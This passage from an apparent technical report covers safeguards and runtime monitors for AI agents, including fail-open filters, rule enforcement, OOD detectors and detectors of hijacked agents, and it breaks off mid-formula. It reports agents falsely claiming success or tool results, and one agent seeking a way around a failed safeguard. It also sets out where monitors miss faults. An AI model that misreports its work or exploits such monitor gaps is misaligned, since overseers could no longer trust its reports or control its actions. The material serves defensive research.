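A computer can also fail when the sensors it uses are working. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' account, reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025). BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the event lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected the pitch. It also reports that the event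 probably occurred while control was switching between two of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). If so, control briefly failed during a changeover that was supposed to maintain it.

On 28 November, Airbus told airlines that radiation from solar flares could affect one type of ELAC running software version L104. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the remedy was to replace L104 with version L103+. European and US regulators made Airbus's instructions mandatory the same day. Kammel and Philip (2025) report in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* that around 6,000 aircraft were affected, most of which needed only a quick update.

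The cause is less certain than the quick response suggests. SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, points out that no solar proton storm was under way in late October, and that most specialists think a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. The difference matters because forecasters can warn of a solar storm, but cosmic rays arrive at any time. The US investigation was still open when its factual report came out, and the report listed the ELAC's software design only as a possible contributing factor. The ATSB had also considered a particle strike as the trigger for Qantas 72, but did not have enough evidence to decide.

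The airlines could make the change quickly because they knew which software version each aircraft was running. A company with hundreds of agents would need a similar record of each agent's model, tools and safeguards to find every deployment with a newly discovered fault.

### When an AI safeguard times out

The same choice arises in AI deployments when a content filter does not respond. Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service that gives companies access to OpenAI's models, runs separate classification models on the main model's input and output. These look for hateful, sexual or violent material and for content about self-harm, and optional ones look for attacks on the model. The filtering system fails open. Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024 version) states that if the system is down or too slow, "your request will still complete without content filtering".

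It is easy to overlook when a content filter fails to run. If the filter blocks a prompt, the customer's software receives an error, and if it blocks an answer, the response gives content filtering as the reason the text stopped. If the filter did not run, the response has the ordinary success code and an ordinary reason for stopping. The only sign is an error in a separate field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Software that checks only the success code will treat unfiltered text as if it had passed the filter.

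This default is defensible because most answers from most applications are harmless, and failing closed would turn every outage of the filter into an outage of every product that uses it. Customers can also choose differently, since a few lines of code can withhold any response that carries the error field. However, the decision should depend on how the text will be used. A person may notice something wrong with an unfiltered answer, but an agent's software may carry out an unfiltered command within a second.

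Air France 447's stall warning had no equivalent of that error field. Its silence could mean that the aircraft was not stalling or that the computers could not determine whether it was. An AI safeguard should be able to return at least three results, such as "pass", "objection" and "no verdict". A dashboard that shows "no alerts" while the monitor is down makes "no verdict" look like "pass".

If an agent and the model that monitors it depend on the same supplier, a partial outage is more dangerous than a total one, which is fairly harmless because it stops both. Suppose they share a rate limit and the migration agent starts retrying a broken writer hundreds of times. The retries could use up the allowance the monitor needs, so its reviews would time out just when the agent was behaving oddly. Giving the monitor its own allowance would remove this common cause of failure, and using another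 supplier for it would remove several others.

An approval service relies on a human, so a timeout may mean that the service is broken or that the approver is away or still thinking. None of these is consent, so the migration agent should treat an unanswered request as a refusal for now. If the approval arrives an hour late, the software should check that the records are unchanged before it lets the remover act on the approval.

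### What each choice would cost the migration

Suppose that, while a safeguard is down, an action has a probability p of being harmful, that the harm would cost H, and that waiting for the safeguard would cost d. Failing closed is cheaper on average if

pH > d.

For a deletion, H might be $20,000, because nobody can restore the records. If one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, pH is $20. If waiting costs $2, the company should wait. A bad write is cheaper, because the old database still has the original. If repairing a bad write costs $100 and one write in 1,000 is wrong, pH is 10 cents, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the agent might as well continue.

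The value of p has to be the probability of damage during the outage. If the network fault that stopped the monitor also made the writer damage one batch in five, pH for a write would rise to $20 and the agent should stop writing. The company will seldom know p during an outage, which is a reason to fail closed wherever waiting is cheap.

| Safeguard that stops answering | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed | Sensible setting |
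|---|---|---|---|
| Approval service for deletions | The remover deletes records that nobody has reviewed, perhaps for good | Old records remain for longer, and staff may go on editing them | Closed |
| Monitoring model | Faulty writes reach the new database, where the company can still repair them | An overnight run stops and may miss its deadline | Closed for deletions, open for a few batches of writes that someone reviews later |
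| Filter for instructions hidden in customer records | A malicious note in a record could redirect the agent | One batch waits, or all of them if the outage lasts | Closed, with the batch set aside |
| Spending meter | The agent may exceed $300 without anyone noticing | The job stops with money left | Closed after the current batch |

A safeguard that fails closed can still leave a batch half-copied, so for writes it should usually take effect between batches. It can interrupt a deletion partway through a batch, because stopping then at least leaves the remaining records intact.

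Failing closed also has side effects. Staff are more likely to switch off a safeguard that often blocks harmless work, and an agent may look for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed. An attacker who overloads a filter can get something past it if it fails open, or stop the service if it fails closed. Keeping the safeguard running is therefore as important as choosing how it fails.

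A safeguard that acts on false data, as in the Qantas case, has neither failed open nor failed closed, so it needs a different remedy. Suppose the company adds software that empties and recopies any batch the checker reports as missing. The checker, reading an hour-old copy of the new database, would report every recent batch as missing. The software would then delete good records and copy them again, spending money each time. If the remover had already cleared a batch from the old database, the software would delete the only remaining copy. The company could require the checker's report to match a second source, such as the writer's own count, before any automatic repair. It could also limit the software to one repair until a person has checked the result, so that a false reading could damage at most one batch.

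## Checking known conditions before each action

The simplest way to detect that an agent has left its validated envelope is to list the envelope's conditions and have a program test them before each action. The program should be separate from the agent, because agents often miss silent faults and misjudge how much budget they need. It can only test precisely stated conditions, such as "at least $40 left", and not vague ones like "the data look reasonable".

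In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) recommends checking a requirement during a run if software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule needs little judgement, and a later review would come too late. For a purchasing agent, the rule that a person must approve any order above €5,000 meets all three criteria. Koch leaves the requirement to rank suppliers fairly, which does not meet all three, to the design of the ranking and to audits. In the migration, the conditions for deleting records are the strongest candidates for these checks, because nobody can undo a deletion.

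### What the program can test

| Condition | Test | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool health | The tool answers a known query correctly within five seconds | It may answer other queries wrongly |
| Response format | All expected fields are present, with 1,000 records in a batch | The values may be false |
| Age of data | The data are newer than the last write to the batch | The time stamp may show when the tool read the data, not when they were last updated |
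| Model and instructions | Both match the versions in the trials | The supplier may change a model without renaming it |
| Remaining budget | At least $40 is left | Recent charges may not have reached the meter |
| Supervisor | The approver has answered a request in the last 15 minutes | The approver may be agreeing without reading |
| World since planning | The records are the same as when the agent made its plan | Something outside those records may have changed |

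Even explicit errors can be hard for a program to interpret. Woo and colleagues wrote rules that recognise common error messages and add a sentence telling the agent to retry, correct the call or stop. On the 1,176 explicit errors in ToolMaze, the rules added the right sentence to 29.8%, the wrong one to 3.9% and none to 66.3%. The researchers had deliberately made the rules cautious and finalised them before looking at ToolMaze. A company that controls its own tools can avoid much of this guesswork by having each tool return a status code that distinguishes these three cases.

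The program should get its facts from the tools and its own log, not from the agent. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 older models on simulated tools. Depending on the model, agents reported a tool's result without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. This was largely due to the surrounding software. Commercial models ran no tool in 469 runs, and in 462 of these the model had written a tool call and a final answer together. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before making the call. Checking the log for a matching call would have caught this.

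### How AgentSpec enforces rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing such rules and software that enforces them. Each rule has three parts:

1. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as the agent being about to transfer money.
2. The check is a condition that makes the event a violation, such as the recipient not being a family member. If a rule lists several conditions, all of them must hold.
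3. The enforcement is what the software then does, such as asking the user to confirm the transfer.

The software can apply rules before an action, after a result comes back, and when the agent reports that it has finished. It can ask the user, stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or tell the model which rule it has broken and have it plan again. Stopping the agent and asking the user both set hard limits on the agent, but the user can override the second.

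In the main test, a coding agent received 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's programs did not contain the bug that the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of programs (333 of 364). Most of the 31 programs they missed were in one category, code that can leak secrets through side effects such as timing. The researchers, acting as the user, let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary.

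The rules also stopped every dangerous action in tests of a household robot. Without them, the robot had carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the category. With the rules, its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios tested. For the coding agent, checking a rule's conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds, while a run lasted an average of 25.4 seconds. That checking time excludes any wait for a person or a second model, and a check that queries a database would take longer.

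Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the tests, so these results show how well rules work against dangers that the rule writers expected. They also had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write rules from a tenth of the cases. On the remaining cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some rules failed because they protected only the sensitive files named in o1's examples. o1 also turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A newer model would probably write better rules, but it would still need a clear description of what to protect.

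### Receipts that suggest another tool

A program can also check a tool's result and let the agent decide how to respond. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used software to learn the properties of normal results from 400 fault-free runs. It might learn that a price is always positive, that an order's status is always one of a few words, or that the customer number in a request reappears in the answer. The software kept a property only if it held in every example. When a later result broke one, the software attached a receipt, a note naming the failed property and listing tools that could help the agent recover. The receipt is a soft limit because the agent could ignore it.

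The researchers tested this on 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, using four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. With the receipts, completed runs rose from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 of 320 (28.1%). In 62 cases a model succeeded only with the receipts, and in 7 it succeeded only without them. A fifth model, from MiniMax, went from 5 completed runs to 20 out of 80. This is a large gain for a small addition, but more than 70% of the runs still failed.

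The gain seems to come from the receipt's list of tools rather than from naming the failed property. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list, agents did no better than they did without a receipt. Restoring it raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. A general warning worked about as well as one that named the exact property, although the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 18 points. The migration agent has only one checker and no other tool to switch to, so it might gain little from a receipt about stale data.

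Receipts also helped mainly when the fault obstructed the task. In a simulated shop where orders had an impossible status, one of the DeepSeek models completed 6 of 50 tasks without receipts and 20 with them. When the payment did not match the items' price, it completed 35 of 50 with or without receipts.

False alarms matter more if the software blocks actions than if it only comments on them. The detector flagged 1.39% of normal ToolMaze results. If the migration agent made four calls for each of its 200 batches, that rate would produce about 11 false alarms. With receipts, these alarms may do little harm overall. On fault-free tasks, agents completed 74 of 114 runs both with and without the monitor, though the outcome differed in ten runs, five in each direction.

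Gurram tested a stricter monitor that withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 475 tasks it withheld 186 answers. When the same model did those tasks without the monitor, it got 100 wrong. Choosing 186 tasks at random would have included about 130 wrong answers, so the monitor did worse than chance. One reason was that it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. A company should therefore try each rule on ordinary runs before letting it block anything.

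### The gap between checking and acting

A condition can change after the program has tested it, because a language model may take many seconds to plan an action and an approver may take minutes to answer. For agents that trade on financial markets, an O'Reilly article proposes saving a snapshot of the data the agent used and comparing it with current data just before placing the order. In the sample settings, the software cancels the order if the price has moved by more than 2%, the agent's holdings have changed at all, or the snapshot is over 30 seconds old. The article gives no test results, but the reasoning is sound.

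A late check narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the price can still change between the comparison and the order. For records in a database, the company can close the gap with a transaction, a group of operations that the database completes in full or not at all. The pseudocode below deletes one batch from the old database. The company's software runs it when the agent asks for the deletion, and "require" means the step ends if the condition is false or the software cannot test it.

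```
delete_batch(b):

    # Is the deployment still as tested?
    require model_version() == TESTED_MODEL
    require fingerprint(instructions()) == TESTED_INSTRUCTIONS
    require account_permissions() == TESTED_PERMISSIONS
    require money_left() >= 40 dollars
    require time_since_last_answer(approver) <= 15 minutes

    # Is this batch safe to delete?
    approval = find_approval(b)
    require approval.decision == "yes"
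    block changes to batch b in the new database
    report = checker.compare(b), waiting at most 5 seconds
    require report contains every expected field
    require report.data_time > time_of_last_write(b)
    require report.matching_records == 1000

    # Check again and act in one transaction
    begin transaction in the old database
        lock the records of batch b
        require fingerprint(records of b) == approval.fingerprint
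        delete the records of b
        write "b deleted" to the log
    commit

    # Also do this if any requirement fails
    cancel any unfinished transaction and release all locks
```

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the records' content, so it changes if anyone edits them. The approval includes the fingerprint of the records the approver saw. Once the software has locked the records, nobody can edit them between the final comparison and the deletion. The transaction covers only the old database, so the software also has to block changes to the new copy before the checker compares the two. Otherwise someone could damage the new copy just after the checker approved it.

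The log entry is part of the transaction, so if the connection fails just after the deletion, the software can check the old database to see whether the deletion took place. The O'Reilly article identifies repeated orders by a code calculated from the job, the step and the order details. The code excludes the market price so that a retry still counts as the same order after the price has moved.

### Monitoring rules in European aviation

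Aviation regulators also want machine-learning systems to monitor their operating conditions, but the European rules are not yet final. In November 2025, EASA, the European aviation regulator, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It had not yet responded to the public comments by September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

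Until then, applicants can consult a concept paper on what EASA is likely to expect. Its second issue covered machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and EASA said that issue was not yet definitive guidance. The latest version, from June 2026, also covers advanced automation. Ryan quotes EASA as expecting new kinds of operation in which the human user may be elsewhere or not involved at all.

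According to Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, the certification guidance before that update called for the system to monitor environmental conditions during operation and to check whether they match the data used in training. For a camera that helps an aircraft land, the system might check whether visibility is within the approved range, which it can do with a list of conditions. Judging whether the camera's images resemble the training images requires a statistical method.

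Monitoring is useful only if the approved conditions have been tested enough. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the guidance requires developers to show complete coverage of the operational design domain, with no critical gaps. Defining the domain is also difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to do it. The migration company would struggle to show complete coverage because its conditions can combine in so many ways.

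### What a list of checks misses

A list of known conditions covers only what its writers thought of. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) applied AgentSpec with three default rules, which guard against deleting files, sending data out and opening system files. The agents' failures included drifting from their role and rewriting their goal, which none of the three rules covers.

Panthi and Abdelfattah measured the same weakness in their monitor. In an audit, it detected 79.6% of ToolMaze's own silent faults, but only about 46% of faults that were based on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the list of properties. The monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about a structured value, such as a number or a status, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. In the migration, it would probably be better at spotting a negative account balance than a wrong sentence in a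 customer's notes.

Values that are each normal can also combine into a state that nobody tested. Suppose the writer takes 4.8 seconds to answer, $41 is left and the approver needs 14 minutes. Each value passes its own check, but slow answers may cause more retries, which cost money when little is left. Trials that pushed only one condition at a time near its limit would not have covered this state.

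The company could turn this into another check by allowing at most one condition to be close to its limit at a time. If each of the six conditions in the validated envelope were close to its limit 5% of the time, independently of the others, the check would stop about 3% of actions. It would stop more actions if one cause, such as a slow network, affected several conditions at once.

Finally, a silent fault can pass every check. Gurram replaced one detail in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs. Among runs in which every call passed the format checks, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The models were old and worked without full descriptions of their tools, so newer agents may detect more of these errors. A format check would still accept all the altered calls.

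A better list would catch some of these faults. If the reader returned batch 117 when the agent had asked for batch 118, the number of records and their format would be right, but comparing the batch numbers would reveal the mistake. If the reader instead swapped two customers' phone numbers, each record would still contain a valid number. The checker would detect the difference between the two databases, unless it used the same faulty code to read the old one.

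## Detecting states nobody listed

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for states that a list of conditions leaves out. It uses statistics to measure how unusual a new input or state is compared with familiar ones. Researchers developed most OOD detection methods for image classifiers, which sort pictures into known classes, and have only recently tried them on agents.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

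A detector consists of a score s(x), which in this notation is higher for stranger inputs, and a threshold λ. It raises an alarm if

s(x) > λ.

The true alarm rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Lowering the score threshold for the alarm raises both. To compare scoring methods without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

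An operator can set the threshold without any unfamiliar examples. Suppose the migration company stores the scores of n normal steps that it did not use to build the detector. For each new step it calculates

p = (1 + number of stored scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that ranking a new score against stored ones turns any out-of-distribution (OOD) score into a statistical test. If the alarm sounds whenever the resulting p-value is at most 0.05, it will misfire on at most 5% of normal steps on average. With 999 stored normal steps, this means the alarm sounds if no more than 49 of them scored at least as high as the new step. The guarantee holds only while normal steps still come from the same conditions as the stored ones, and it does not cover how many unfamiliar steps the detector catches.

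### Three families of scores

The oldest family uses a classifier's confidence. A classifier gives each class k a raw number f_k, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest probability as a measure of how familiar an input is:

max_k exp(f_k) / Σ_c exp(f_c).

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe this baseline as still competitive on harder modern benchmarks. But *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which tested confidence scores on brain recordings, concludes that they reflect the model's uncertainty and are unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar data. The scores did help predict how often the model was right, except when they were very high.

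A second family measures distance. Just before a network gives its answer, it has reduced the input to a list of numbers, its features e(x). The Mahalanobis distance compares these with the average features μ_c of each known class:

d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where Σ describes how much the features normally vary, alone and together. If response times often vary by a second but record counts hardly ever change, a two-second delay adds little to the distance and a missing record adds a lot. Later versions correct for variation that all classes share (relative Mahalanobis, 2021) or rescale the features (Mahalanobis++, 2025), and another method uses the distance to the nearest familiar examples instead. All of them depend on which familiar examples the operator happened to collect. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) finds that this source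 of variation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class, so halving it takes four times as many.

The third family includes energy and likelihood. The energy-based score is

T log Σ_c exp(f_c / T),

where T is a constant, often 1, and a higher value means a more familiar input. It uses information that the probabilities discard. With two classes, logits of 10 and 8 give a top probability of 88%, and so do logits of 2 and 0, but the energy-based scores are 10.1 and 2.1. According to *Catalyst* (2026), energy has become the basis of most logit-based methods, and newer ones such as ReAct and ASH first trim or reshape the network's internal activity. A likelihood score comes from a separate model of the familiar data, which estimates how probable the input is under that data.

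### Whether detection is possible without assumptions

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method can work for every kind of unfamiliar data. They count detection as learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best possible detector, given enough familiar data, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be. Let α be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. A detector's error is then

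R(α) = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in and R_out are its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When the two kinds of input overlap, so that some inputs could be either, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so the algorithm produces the same detector whatever α is. Plotted against α, that detector's error is a straight line.
2. A detector that never raises an alarm makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that always does makes none on unfamiliar inputs. The lowest possible error is therefore zero at both ends of the plot.
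3. Between the ends, the overlap forces every detector to make some errors, so the lowest possible error rises above zero.
4. A detector close to the lowest error at both ends would have almost no error in between, which the overlap rules out. No single detector can be close to the best for every α.

When the migration company's checker reports that 1,000 records match, it could have read current data or an hour-old copy. If the rest of the recorded data is the same in both cases, no score can distinguish them.

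Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, under conditions that many ordinary detectors meet. A finite sample leaves infinitely many places where unfamiliar data could lie. They found that detection is learnable in some cases, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough, or, under suitable conditions, when unfamiliar inputs always lie at least a fixed distance from familiar ones. A longer version by Fang, Li and Liu (2024), *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, adapts the theory to the measures researchers commonly report and also contains both impossibility results and exceptions.

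Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the original definition is too strict because it requires one sample size large enough for every case. If the sample size can vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive. For example, if unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance τ from familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within τ of an example it has seen and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples accumulate. But Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even under their looser definition.

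The theorems therefore don't rule out detectors that work when unfamiliar states differ enough from familiar ones. A missing tool probably changes an agent's records a lot, whereas two swapped phone numbers barely change them. Consistent with this, *BootOOD* (2025) reports that common detection scores often stop improving on image benchmarks where the unfamiliar pictures resemble the familiar classes.

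### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues raise a different objection, that neither distance scores nor confidence scores give the probability that an input came from outside the training distribution. A distance score measures whether a network's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures how hard it is for the classifier to choose between the classes it knows.

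In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features largely overlapped, and using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that a real detector lacks. It still made errors, and they treat its error rate as the minimum for any score based on those features. On a difficult test, this minimum was over 5% even for a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

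Irrelevant features cause further errors. When the researchers kept only the features most useful for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one set made detection worse on others, and an operator does not know in advance which set will appear.

A classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. A familiar photograph containing several objects has no single correct label, so the classifier is rightly unsure about it. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence-type scores failed to flag over 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 models. Another model classified whether one sentence followed from another with 96.3% accuracy, but at the same 95% acceptance rate, its scores failed to flag over 92% of examples from each of two other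 datasets.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to be unsure about sample outliers | Detection improved on most tests with new classes, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by over 10% |
| Add a class for "anything else" | A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers in this class detected bottles and cans, but not hamsters or mice |
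| Measure uncertainty about the model itself | This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, so detection gets worse |
| Combine distance and confidence | It helped with some models and datasets but not others |
| Use larger models and more data | Detection improved, but very slowly on the hardest test |
| Estimate the likelihood of the input | Better models of the familiar data were sometimes worse detectors |

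The last result is less odd than it looks. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a curve of the same width (a standard deviation of 1) centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood. But the ratio that matters,

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.002 at −2. Nobody can calculate its numerator without knowing something about the unfamiliar data.

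There seems to be no direct rebuttal of this argument, but later work has narrowed it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that some benchmarks had labelled a class as unfamiliar although the detector's reference data included it, so a poor result there may come from a flaw in the test. *MOOD* (2026) studied models that predict the properties of materials. In two of its five tasks, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar data found a weak signal in the features (AUROC 0.60) that standard detectors mostly missed, so a better scoring method might help. In the other three it found no signal, and only a different network could help. The brain-recording study suggests using two alarms, one for data unlike the training data and one for uncertain predictions.

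Li and colleagues have shown that a low score is poor evidence that an input is familiar, but a high score may still be a useful warning. The migration company could treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, but it should not delete anything just because no alarm was raised.

### Unfamiliar and unsafe

Even a perfect OOD detector would not identify which steps will go wrong. Suppose one batch contains 1,000 customers of a Thai subsidiary, with names in a script that none of the trials included. A detector would probably flag the batch, but the layout is normal and the agent copies the records correctly. In another batch, a retry has just damaged the new records. The checker reads a copy made an hour ago, before the damage, and reports 1,000 matches. The report looks like hundreds of earlier ones, so the agent asks for permission to delete the originals.

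| | Agent copes | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | An ordinary batch | The checker's report comes from an old copy |
| Unfamiliar state | Names in a new script | Payment disputes that the agent copies as ordinary customer records |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs. In their experiments, very good results at detecting out-of-distribution inputs could give a false impression of safety, and did not identify the monitor that caught errors best. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a model usually gets some of its own training examples wrong, so a familiar input doesn't guarantee a correct output. An unfamiliar input can also get a correct output, which weakens one of Li and colleagues' examples. One of the two datasets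 in their language test uses the same three labels as the model's training data, so the model may have labelled many of the missed examples correctly. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes measures that jointly assess how a system handles unfamiliar inputs and its own errors.

Failed agent runs often look like normal ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families. In domains where only the agent could act, it wrongly claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs. Five other language models, used as judges, were poor at detecting these false claims, with an AUROC of at most 0.65 across five ways of prompting them. They relied on how confident the agent's closing message sounded. A simple detector based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training.

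### Anomalies in whole runs

An agent can take a normal step at the wrong time, such as a deletion before the check that should come first. Detectors for agents therefore often score the whole sequence of steps.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small network on 5,752 good runs to check whether an agent's steps suit the task and whether their sequence resembles a normal one. GPT-5 created bad runs for testing by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones. The network caught 91% of these, and 94% of its alarms were right. On the F1 score, which combines those two percentages, the network reached 0.92, compared with 0.53 to 0.69 for general-purpose anomaly detectors. Gemini Flash 1.5, an older language model, reached 0.95 but took 603 milliseconds per run, compared with 32 for the network.

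Advani gives no false alarm rate, but the published figures imply that about 5% of good runs set off an alarm. The network caught 86% and 92% of bad runs in two outside collections, but those collections contain no good runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Run length is a more practical problem for the migration, which takes hundreds of steps. The F1 score fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more.

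In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also aimed to find the faulty step, so that an agent could return to the point before it. They built a set of 63,484 runs, half of them normal and half containing an inserted error, a needless detour or a failure to stop. After training on this set, a model with four billion parameters reached an F1 score of 82%, up from 70%, and identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, up from 6%. It also did well on a type of task left out of its training, although it found the faulty step less often there. The untrained models in the comparison had at most eight billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models. The paper doesn't report a false alarm rate either.

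Both tests used a far higher share of bad runs than a company should expect to see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited 11 such evaluations, including these two. In the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, 16% to 86% of runs were bad, and no evaluation varied the share. Their own experiments used agents hijacked by an attacker's hidden instructions. A simple detector based on tool use had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77% of hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one.

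New tools caused many more false alarms. The researchers simulated them by hiding the names of more and more existing tools. With every name hidden, the detector's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the rate of a second detector, which read the sequence of calls, rose from 4.5% to 74%. An ordinary update to an agent's tools can therefore take a detector outside its own validated envelope. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the second detector's rate between 5% and 7%. None of the detectors trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another.

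A language model that checked each action against the user's request did work on the second benchmark. With a Llama model, it caught 90% of hijacked runs and flagged 17% of normal ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% and flagged 4%. Other detectors have flagged far more normal data, including one mentioned in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) that flagged 66.7%.

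Another approach is to look for a gradual change in the mix of actions. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose comparing recent tool calls with a reference period by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i),

where P_i and Q_i are the recent and reference shares of tool i. If the migration agent normally used its four tools equally, D would be zero. If repeated retries raised the writer's share to 70% and left 10% for each of the others, D would be 0.45 (using natural logarithms). The proposal also tightens the threshold when several such measures run at once, because each adds its own false alarms. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested it on real data.

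### Repeated samples and signals inside the model

An operator can also ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites two such methods, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. The second groups answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ_m p_m log₂ p_m,

where p_m is the share of answers with meaning m. If the migration agent proposed a retry in four samples out of five and a stop in the fifth, H would be 0.72, and if all five agreed it would be 0. The company would have to sample the agent's plans without carrying them out. Agreement is weak evidence when a tool is at fault, because five samples based on the same stale report can all be wrong in the same way. Sampling also multiplies the cost. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids this by adapting OOD scores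 to detect errors in reasoning from a single answer.

Signals from inside the model need no extra calls. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recorded a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, just before each action. They scored step t by its distance from successful runs:

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d,

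where h_t is the list of d activations, and μ and σ are their averages and standard deviations in the successful runs. The run's score is its highest z_t. No failed runs are necessary to build the detector.

On 660 customer-service runs, of which 64 succeeded, this score had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for the number of steps alone, 0.551 for a comparison of the text, and 0.433 for a language model acting as judge. Failing runs are often longer, so a complicated detector may have learned little besides length. After the researchers corrected for length, their score's AUROC fell to 0.679. On failures without any tool error it was 0.624, which is the fairest measure of how well the score detects failures with no outward sign. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also compares internal signals with a baseline that uses only length.

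The method requires access to activations, which a company that uses a model through an API normally doesn't have. It also needs enough successful runs in each domain, and a new set whenever the agent changes. If the supplier replaced the migration agent's model, the company would have no valid reference runs just when it most wanted them.

### Rare events and false alarms

Even a good detector is usually wrong when it raises an alarm about something rare. The share of alarms that are right, the precision, is

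precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR],

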